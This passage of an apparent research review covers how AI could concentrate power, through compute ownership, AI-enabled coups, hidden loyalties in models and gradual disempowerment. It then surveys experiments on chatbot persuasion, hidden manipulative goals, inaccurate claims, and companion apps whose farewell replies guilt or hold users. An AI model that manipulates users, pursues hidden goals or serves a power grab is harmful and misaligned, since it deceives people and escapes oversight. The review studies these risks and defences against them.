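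The paper describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, but this is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs, subsidies and services. The Gulf states are instead evidence that a government can keep its citizens comfortable while giving them little say. Norway also has a great deal of oil income but remains democratic, probably in part because its democratic institutions were well established before it found oil. It also still needs its citizens to work.

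Pensioners are harder for the argument to explain. They do little paid work and serve in no army, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between explicit means of influence, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the implicit influence people have because institutions cannot function without them. If voting is an independent source of power, citizens whom AI has made economically unnecessary could protect themselves as pensioners do. If voting works only because officials and soldiers would refuse to cancel an election, replacing them with AI puts the vote at risk. The example of pensioners cannot settle which is true, because they have always lived alongside workers and soldiers whom the state did need.

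### What AI would have to replace

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people across nearly all mental work, including the parts earlier machines left to them. They also describe pressures that could speed up the change. A firm whose managers check every decision may lose to one that lets AI systems decide. Employers must pay social contributions on a clerk's wages and follow rules about working hours, while few comparable rules apply to software. And if people expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, which makes the switch to AI more necessary.

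In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has progressed rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. This limits what AI can replace today, but the limit may not last, and Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Physical work is a separate obstacle, because a state that can automate its tax office still needs people to repair its power lines unless it also has capable robots.

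Replacing people's *cooperation* also requires the AI system to obey. A clerk may refuse to delete a file she knows to be evidence. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests too, so replacing the clerk removes this check only if somebody has made the AI system more obedient than she was. Whoever decides what a model will refuse therefore holds some of the power the clerks used to have.

### Who has the computing power, the models and the users

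Training and running the strongest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures chips' computing power by the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same amount. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

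The companies that own the chips are not always the ones that develop the models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Computing power used (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
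| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents working at the time if new chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of the total. Much of the rest runs smaller developers' models, openly available models and recommender systems. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its AI compute for recommender systems, so the table leaves out much of the power that companies hold through their feeds.

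The developers' share of the world's computing power could grow quickly. Epoch AI illustrates this with two companies that together start with 20% of the total and quadruple their computing power each year, while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five. They could not continue at that rate for long afterwards, because they would be using nearly all the world's chips.

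Very few organisations can afford to keep up with the growth in AI computing power. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a developer that only doubles its computing power every year falls behind. But Anthropic's growth shows that a company can still catch up with the leader if enough customers and investors pay for it.

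The users are concentrated as well, with more than a billion people a week on ChatGPT alone.

These figures support the claim that few actors control the strongest AI, but those actors also depend on one another. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a competitor that is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft can choose who rents its chips, but that does not let it decide what ChatGPT tells people. The chip counts do not show whether these companies will restrain one another or mostly protect their common interests, which is a political question.

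### Seizure, drift and market concentration

People who accept most of these steps still disagree about the outcome. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, such as political leaders, military officers or executives of an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. People who seized power in the past needed many others to help them or at least stand aside, but a group with sufficiently capable AI systems would need far fewer.

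Davidson and colleagues identify three sources of danger. Leaders might deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone might secretly train such a loyalty into systems that other institutions trust and use. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. They propose safeguards including rules against AI systems helping with such plans, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the same capabilities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns of "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence". It recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

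Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence without anyone seizing power. Firms adopt AI to compete, governments adopt it to keep up with other governments, and individuals adopt it because it is patient and cheap. Each decision may be sensible, but together they make institutions less dependent on people and so less responsive to them. Losing influence in one area can then weaken people's influence in others, for example when a company uses its profits from replacing workers to lobby against regulation.

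Attempts to protect people's incomes can also weaken their political influence. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people have enough to live on, but they depend on a state they used to fund. This reduces their economic leverage over the state and increases its leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues think people in this situation might remain prosperous while losing influence, an outcome they call *relative disempowerment*. In the worst case, *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

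In this version, the owners of AI may not hold power either. A chief executive who insists on understanding every decision may lose to a competitor who approves whatever the system recommends. If the winner can do nothing but approve, he has a title and a large income but controls very little. This is the most original and most speculative part of the paper. An owner who can replace the system or sell the company still has considerable power, even if he seldom understands what the system is doing.

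Writers who focus on ordinary economic concentration make more modest predictions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how platforms use algorithms to set pay, monitor work and choose whom to hire, and can change these arrangements faster than workers can organise. Drivers and couriers find it harder to bargain as a group when software manages each of them separately. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that workers do not automatically share in the gains from new technology, because those gains tend to go to whoever has the power to claim them.

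AI companies may not be the ones that gain most from AI. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, who gains is a hard economic question that depends on several *elasticities*, which measure how strongly supply or demand responds to price. If a hospital replaces its billing clerks with AI software, and many developers sell equally good versions, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of supplying it, and the hospital keeps most of the savings or passes them on to patients. If only one developer can supply the software, it can charge almost as much as the clerks used to cost. If chips are the bottleneck, chip makers may gain the most.

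*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by similar disagreements. People who hold the *dominance doctrine* expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower all others. Those who hold the *extinction doctrine* expect humanity to lose control of such systems, suddenly or gradually. Supporters of the *replacement doctrine* expect AI to do much of people's work. Many of them worry about concentrated wealth, but they expect people to keep taking part in the economy, even if only as owners and consumers. The table applies similar distinctions to the three versions discussed here.

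| | Seizure by a small group | Gradual disempowerment | Market concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone intend it? | Yes | Nobody has to | Companies intend profit, not rule |
| Who gains power? | The group | AI systems, and perhaps some owners for a time | Owners of whatever is scarcest |
| Must the AI obey its owners? | Yes | Each system may, while people still lose influence | Mostly |
| Can people reverse it? | Only with great difficulty | Perhaps not, once it has gone far enough | Usually, through taxes, competition law and elections |

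The versions of this argument also support conflicting policies. Anyone worried about market concentration may want a strong government that can tax and break up AI companies. Davidson and colleagues would ask what stops the head of that government from using the strongest AI against opponents. Making AI systems more obedient to their operators reduces the risk that the systems act on their own but makes them more useful to someone planning a coup. That person would also be taking a risk, because he would have to trust the system with enough control that it could take the country for itself.

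### Open models, rivals and slow institutions

*Open-weight models* are ones whose developers publish the weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. The best are some months behind the strongest closed models, and Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. This is a strong objection to the idea of a lasting monopoly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a future in which AI capabilities "become monopolized", but a hospital that dislikes its provider's prices can do its billing with an open model released months earlier.

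A lag of some months matters more in a conflict. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in the dominance doctrine expect small leads to grow because, once AI systems do most AI research, the developer with the best system also improves fastest. If so, an open model that is good enough for billing may be no defence against a group with a much stronger one. Publishing a model does nothing to slow gradual disempowerment and may speed it up, because cheap models give more firms a reason to replace people.

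Competition between developers also has mixed effects. It limits what any one company can charge and makes one group less likely to gain exclusive access to the strongest AI. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, however, competition drives the process. If ten AI companies compete for the hospital's business, the hospital has more choice, but any of their products could replace its clerks.

AI also gives ordinary people new abilities. When a chatbot explains a contract to a builder who cannot afford a lawyer, his client may lose some power over him. But bargaining power is relative, and the client can use the same chatbot. The builder gains most when the client already had expert help and he had none. If both sides only use the chatbot to write longer letters, neither may gain much.

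Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make the broadest objection. They call AI transformative but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes more than progress in AI will. For example, AI may well find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years. They think institutions provide stability during the change but need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which nobody treated as a separate species even though they changed society enormously.

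Slow adoption of AI gives unions, courts and parliaments time to respond. It makes a sudden seizure of power less likely, unless armies and security services adopt AI much faster than hospitals do. It is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is already slow. They would reply that competition gradually weakens the obstacles to adoption, because organisations that wait lose to those that do not. That reply is convincing for an online shop but less so for a tax office, which no competitor can put out of business, though governments do compete with one another.

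*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. In the hospital example, the remaining clerks keep their leverage if progress stalls when the software can do 90% of each bill. Epoch AI argues that computing power cannot keep growing at its recent rate unless AI transforms the economy, because annual investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion. It does not predict a sudden stop.

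Greater concentration of power would not necessarily lead to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks permanent disempowerment into a series of changes: people hand important decisions to AI systems, lose meaningful influence over them, and then lose every realistic way of getting that influence back. Each change needs its own evidence. Suppose a city council lets software decide who receives housing benefit. The council still has control as long as it can overrule the software or go back to employing officials. After twenty years, it may have the same legal right but nobody left who understands the rules. Figures on who owns the world's chips cannot establish that such a loss of control has happened or will happen.

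### What would count against the argument

The argument combines economic reasoning, historical analogy and scenarios. Economic reasoning can show that people lose bargaining power if AI becomes a good enough substitute for them, but not whether or when it will. Historical analogies show that governments which depend less on their people have often been less accountable. But no past government has been able to do without human officials and soldiers, so the analogies are weakest for the case that matters most to the argument, a government that can. Scenarios such as a coup or a slow loss of influence show how the steps could fit together and help people find weak points, but added detail does not make a scenario more probable. The chip counts are estimates of present conditions and bear directly only on the claim that few actors control the strongest AI.

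Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures including labour's share of GDP, AI's share counted separately, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money they spend without supervision. If AI came to do most office work and labour's share stayed near 60% for many years, that would be strong evidence against the claim that AI takes away people's bargaining power. A fall in labour's share would support the claim but would not show that people had also lost political power. To test that, researchers would have to check whether governments that get more of their revenue from AI companies become less responsive to voters. If several such governments kept fair elections, allowed protest and continued to lose court cases, the comparison with oil states would be much weaker.

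The claim about concentration is easier to test. It would be weaker if the largest companies' share of computing power fell, or if open-weight models caught up with closed ones and kept pace. The largest companies' share rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025, which supports the claim so far, but this is less than two years of data.

The absence of AI-enabled coups so far is weak evidence that they are unlikely, because Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI systems much better at replacing soldiers and officials than today's. Testing the conditions such a coup requires would provide more useful evidence. Researchers can plant a hidden loyalty in a model and see whether independent auditors find it, and they can test whether models refuse to help someone take power unlawfully. A developer could also let outside bodies check whether its staff have access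 to much stronger systems than anyone else. If auditors reliably found the planted loyalties, models refused even when their own developer gave the order, and no group had access to much stronger systems than others, the case for expecting a coup would be much weaker.

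## Controlled experiments on AI influence

Benn and Lazar's argument about elections depends on whether an AI system can move voters by even half a percentage point. Controlled experiments can test this by randomly assigning some people to talk to a chatbot, then comparing their opinions with those of people who didn't. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the conversation, not from the kind of people who like talking to chatbots.

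### Moving voters

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran controlled experiments on AI influence before three national elections and published them as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). In the US experiment, 2,306 citizens gave their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The chatbot had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts, and each conversation lasted three rounds of messages.

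On a scale from 0 to 100, the chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, and the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, Polskie Radio reports. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate moved less. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The chatbots' effects were larger in Canada and Poland, averaging about ten points according to Smithsonian Magazine. The largest shift was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which many voters probably had weaker opinions than on Trump.

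About a third of the effect remained a month later. A point on a rating scale is not a percentage point of the vote, but if it were, a three-point shift would shrink to one point after a month. Moving the whole electorate by half a point would then require half of all voters to have such a conversation, with no rival chatbot arguing the other way. A campaign would struggle to arrange that many conversations, but the provider of a chatbot that people already consult every week might not.

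*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a British study, is the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive. In it, 76,977 adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each model had instructions to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

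| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same software with commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
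| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from *post-training*, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. Most users would not have known that the model had changed. A developer can therefore, perhaps unintentionally, make a chatbot considerably more persuasive through an update that nobody outside the company can inspect.

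The result for open models bears on the argument that AI concentrates power. When software chose its replies, the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build very persuasive systems. That is probably right, but the software that chose the small model's replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, which they had trained on 56,283 conversations with paid participants.

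Not every experiment has found that conversation helps. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor interactive exchanges on controversial American issues were clearly more persuasive than generic messages. Their result for tailoring fits the British study, where using information about the participant added less than half a point. The two studies' results differ on conversation, where the British study deserves more weight because its sample was exceptionally large and it found the advantage with two different models.

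### Persuasion by the number of facts

Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight instructions for making a model persuasive, and the instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between the study's conditions, and for 75% among models that commercial developers had post-trained. Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly. In Canada, the chatbot's effect fell by more than half when they prevented it from citing facts and data,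 according to Science in Poland.

This is a problem for the view that manipulation is wrong because it bypasses reason. The usual examples of bypassing reason are guilt, fear and flattery, but a chatbot that offers evidence seems to appeal to reason. Participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the influence was not hidden. If they changed their minds because they had learned something, the experiments recorded rational persuasion, and the only objection left is that a machine did the persuading.

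But rational persuasion requires evidence that a person can examine and reject, and participants had little opportunity to do that. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, or about one every 20 seconds in a nine-minute conversation. A participant could have looked up any one claim but not all of them, and may have taken the number of claims as a sign that the case was strong.

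Many of the claims were also wrong. Across the British study, an AI system that searched the web rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining every method that increased persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. In Lin's experiments, the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though all the chatbots had the same instruction to be truthful.

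Inaccurate claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* summarizes the research as showing that chatbots are equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Their better evidence is that, among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive. If false claims were as persuasive as true ones, participants were unable to tell good evidence from bad.

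Whether these conversations were manipulative depends on the definition. Klenk's fits the reply-choosing software almost perfectly, because the software chose from at least twelve drafts the one it predicted would change the participant's opinion most, whether or not that draft revealed any reasons. Noggle would look for a mistake, and could find one in the false beliefs or in the impression that many claims make a strong case. Susser and colleagues would have trouble objecting to anything except deliberate falsehoods.

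Tarsney's test is whether people moved towards what they would believe with full information and time to think. A comparison with a control group that had no persuasive conversation cannot show this. The closest evidence comes from *DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt and colleagues, which compares the effects of language models with those of deliberative polls, in which people study balanced material and discuss it before giving their opinions. *The Hidden Puppet Master*, by Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), reports that opinions tended to change in the same direction after conversations with the models as in the polls. This suggests that at least some persuasion by AI moves people towards the views they would hold with better information. It does not show this for a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, which would do so whether or not the evidence supported that side.

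### Manipulative tactics and whether they work

Several experiments have found AI models more persuasive than people, including political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade. But a change of opinion does not show how the model caused it, so Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured the model's methods and their results separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which developed the model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro.

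They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or impairs a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. In their view, manipulation always does process harm, but it does outcome harm only if it works and the resulting belief or choice is bad for that person. They estimate process harm by how often the model uses manipulative tactics (*propensity*) and outcome harm by how much people's beliefs or behaviour change (*efficacy*).

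Efficacy is a rough proxy for harm. If a chatbot talks someone out of a risky investment, efficacy rises even though that person may be better off. It also rises when honest arguments persuade people, so the researchers call it "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy".

The research included nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 for Americans) between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger but with a higher risk of side effects. In the policy studies, they gave their view on a question such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public places.

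The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three ways of learning more. A third read cards with arguments that favoured one option. Another third talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option and instructions not to deceive or invent anything. The rest talked to a version of Gemini that also had a hidden goal but was explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards participants could act on their opinion by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or giving up part of a bonus of a few dollars. They believed all this was real, but the researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told them so at the end.

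The percentages in this table follow from the study's counts. The rows on switching include only people who at first preferred the other option.

| Result | Cards | Chatbot with hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: switched to the promoted side | 31% | 46% | 49% |
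| Policy: signed a petition for that side | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave bonus money to that side | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial of a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report such differences as odds ratios. In finance, among people who talked to the chatbot told to manipulate, 327 switched and 175 did not, for odds of 1.87. Among those who read the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, for odds of 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.4. The ratio was 2.1 for policy and 1.4 for health.

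In finance and policy, talking to the chatbot clearly changed more minds than reading the cards. Behaviour changed less. The differences in donations and paying for a supplement were small enough to be due to chance. More people signed petitions after talking to the chatbot than after reading the cards, but the petition always matched the participant's final opinion, and the study counted only signatures for the side that the chatbot or the cards had promoted. The chatbot may therefore have produced more signatures by persuading more people to take that side, without making anyone more willing to act.

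Comparing the chatbot with the cards does not isolate the effect of manipulation, because only the chatbot holds a conversation and people can learn different amounts from each. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in finance the conversation may have helped people understand the choice. In health, participants found the chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The cards looked like reviews by other customers and were unusually convincing.

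The two chatbots are the better comparison because they differed only in their instructions. Another AI model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and attacks on a group of outsiders. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot given only a hidden goal. Yet in these conversations the two were about equally effective on every measure, with no reliable advantage for the one told to manipulate.

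That result did not hold for every subject. In health, the chatbot told to manipulate got 55% of people to switch, compared with 41% for the other chatbot. In finance, it was better at strengthening preferences people already had. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown whether more frequent tactics explain these differences. The conclusion that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy is sound for policy but less certain for health and finance.

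People changed their minds less often when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it attacked outsiders or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and the cause may run the other way. For example, a chatbot might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

The counts are uncertain. The model that did the counting was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on difficult ones it agreed with human judges only 57% of the time. Experts agreed with it only slightly more than expected by chance. Such counts can show that one set of instructions produces far more blatant manipulation than another, but they would be poor evidence that a particular reply was manipulative.

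Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries and conclude that results from one place may not apply in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed a reliable difference. For example, Indian participants were more willing to commit money on policy and health. However, these comparisons combine people who talked to the chatbot with people who read the cards, so they show that the tasks produced different results in India, but not that the chatbot's influence was different there.

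### Hidden goals

Even the less manipulative chatbot in the DeepMind study had a goal that participants did not know about. Other experiments suggest that the goal may matter more than the tactics. In a 2025 study by Sabour and colleagues, summarised by Shen and colleagues, people shifted towards harmful financial and emotional choices after talking to chatbots with hidden objectives. Chatbots given only a hidden objective were nearly as effective as those also given explicit psychological strategies.

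Shen and colleagues studied this with everyday requests for advice. Their 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, chose a question such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o for at least five turns. Some of the chatbots had a harmful hidden goal, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot or getting her to reveal personal data. Others had a hidden goal meant to benefit her, or no hidden goal. Participants rated a statement related to their question before and after the conversation. Those who chose the question about loneliness rated the statement that AI can provide emotional or mental health support.

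Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, counting changes in either direction, but the typical participant's rating hardly changed and a minority's changed a lot. The researchers then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasive language on the conversations. The tactics detected had almost no relation to how much a participant's rating had changed. Only a general score for how persuasive the chatbot seemed was reliably related to the change, and only weakly (a correlation of 0.14, where 1 is perfect). Language models that predicted the change directly from the conversation did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Adding information about the participant's personality and background hardly improved their predictions.

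*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses simulated people, suggests the opposite. In it, 13 models gave advice in 1,000 scenarios to a user played by GPT-4o. The more manipulative the adviser, the less the simulated user resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. That figure compares averages over 200 conversations each, which removes most of the variation between individuals. A version of GPT-4o also scored the conversations, so the way GPT-4o models people's responses to manipulation may have shaped both the user's behaviour and the scores.

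Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated users and found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies, compared with 30.3% with real people under the same kind of instructions. Simulations are useful for comparing how models behave and are much cheaper than studies with people, but they can't replace those studies for testing whether manipulation works.

A writing assistant with a hidden slant can affect users' views without holding a conversation with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) reported the early experiment with 1,506 writers that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. They also had 500 other people judge the finished posts, and found the slant in both the posts and the writers' own opinions.

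A follow-up study, *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026), examined how this happens through interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them had become a central part of the work, replacing thinking of ideas and putting them into words. The writers did not notice the assistant's influence. They felt fully in control because in principle they could always edit the text.

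The participants did control each sentence, but they had partly given up deciding which ideas to consider. The assistant did not need to use guilt or fear to influence them, so a reviewer looking for manipulative tactics would find nothing wrong with its suggestions. The reviewer would have to compare many suggestions to see that they all favored the same side.

### Labels and warnings

Many laws address hidden influence by requiring companies to disclose it, but the experiments give little support to the simplest kind of disclosure. Lin's chatbot persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to, so knowing about an attempt at persuasion is not enough to stop it. Because every participant had this warning, the experiment could not test whether the warning weakened the effect. The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues did compare readers with and without a warning, and found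 that labels on the sponsored books made no reliable difference.

A much more detailed warning did work. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who wanted help with money towards risky decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply, and clicking the tag highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained the goal it might serve. People who had these disclosures moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, 78% less than the 15.3 points for people without them.

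Part of the reduction may come from participants guessing what the researchers expected, since people who have just read several notices about manipulation may be reluctant to report that it worked. Their opinion of the chatbot's ethics also fell further (by 0.85 standard deviations) than their intention to follow its advice (0.52), so some evidently thought badly of the chatbot but still planned to follow some of its advice. Earlier research cited in the paper found that disclosure can backfire, for example when people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust.

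Even after the notice, participants challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than one in twenty messages, while two in five messages carried on the conversation. People who more often carried on without objecting tended to move further towards the hidden goal, though this correlation does not show that objecting protected anyone.

The greatest obstacle to using such a system is that the interface relied on a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, stating the tactic and goal it was going to use. Users of commercial chatbots have no access to anything similar. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other on a set of 100 replies, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all.

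The chatbot in the experiment was also manipulative in every conversation. Nobody tested the effect of false warnings. If a detector often gave them, people might learn to ignore it or to distrust good advice.

A hidden goal is easier to disclose than a tactic, because the company that gives a chatbot its instructions can publish the goal. But the experiment disclosed goals and tactics together, so it doesn't show how much learning the goal alone would protect people.

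### Repeated use and serious harm

The longest of these experiments followed people for a month after a single conversation. In the British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after that month. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might be influenced a little more each time, or might learn to discount what it recommends. An experiment with only one conversation can't show which of these happens.

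The finding that personal information adds little to persuasion has a similar limit. The models in the British study had a participant's opinion, her reasons for it and, in some versions, facts such as her age and politics. An assistant that had read a year of her messages would have far more information about her. Researchers also disagree about simpler kinds of tailoring. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

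The participants had also agreed to take part. In the British study they could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they continued for seven, which suggests that many were interested. Hackenburg and colleagues still doubt that people would often choose to have long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot in ordinary life. Vargiu and Nai add that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. Both points apply less to advice about money, health or shopping, which people ask chatbots for without encouragement.

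Research ethics limit what researchers can learn from experiments about serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues could put a few dollars at risk, but not someone's savings, and they did not study companionship, romance or mental health. Shen and colleagues avoided scenarios that involved self-harm or illegal acts. An experimenter may not try to persuade a lonely person to give up his friends. Evidence of such harm has to come from people's ordinary use of these systems, where chatbots are not randomly assigned.

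## Observed use and reported incidents

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a farewell in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer ones. The more messages people had exchanged, the more likely they were to say goodbye. When users say goodbye, an app that earns money from the time they spend on it gets a clear signal that they are about to leave.

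The researchers tested how six apps respond to that signal. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a chatbot and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand. They judged 59% of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

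The study's best-known figure, 37%, excludes Flourish. Including all six apps lowers it to 31%. Neither figure is the chance that a real user gets such a reply, because the study weighted each app equally regardless of how many users it had, and real users may have talked to the same character for months. The differences between apps are more informative. Flourish, for example, shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without such a reply.

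The researchers then tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and receive one of six replies. Participants could end the conversation at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

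| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further time (seconds) | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
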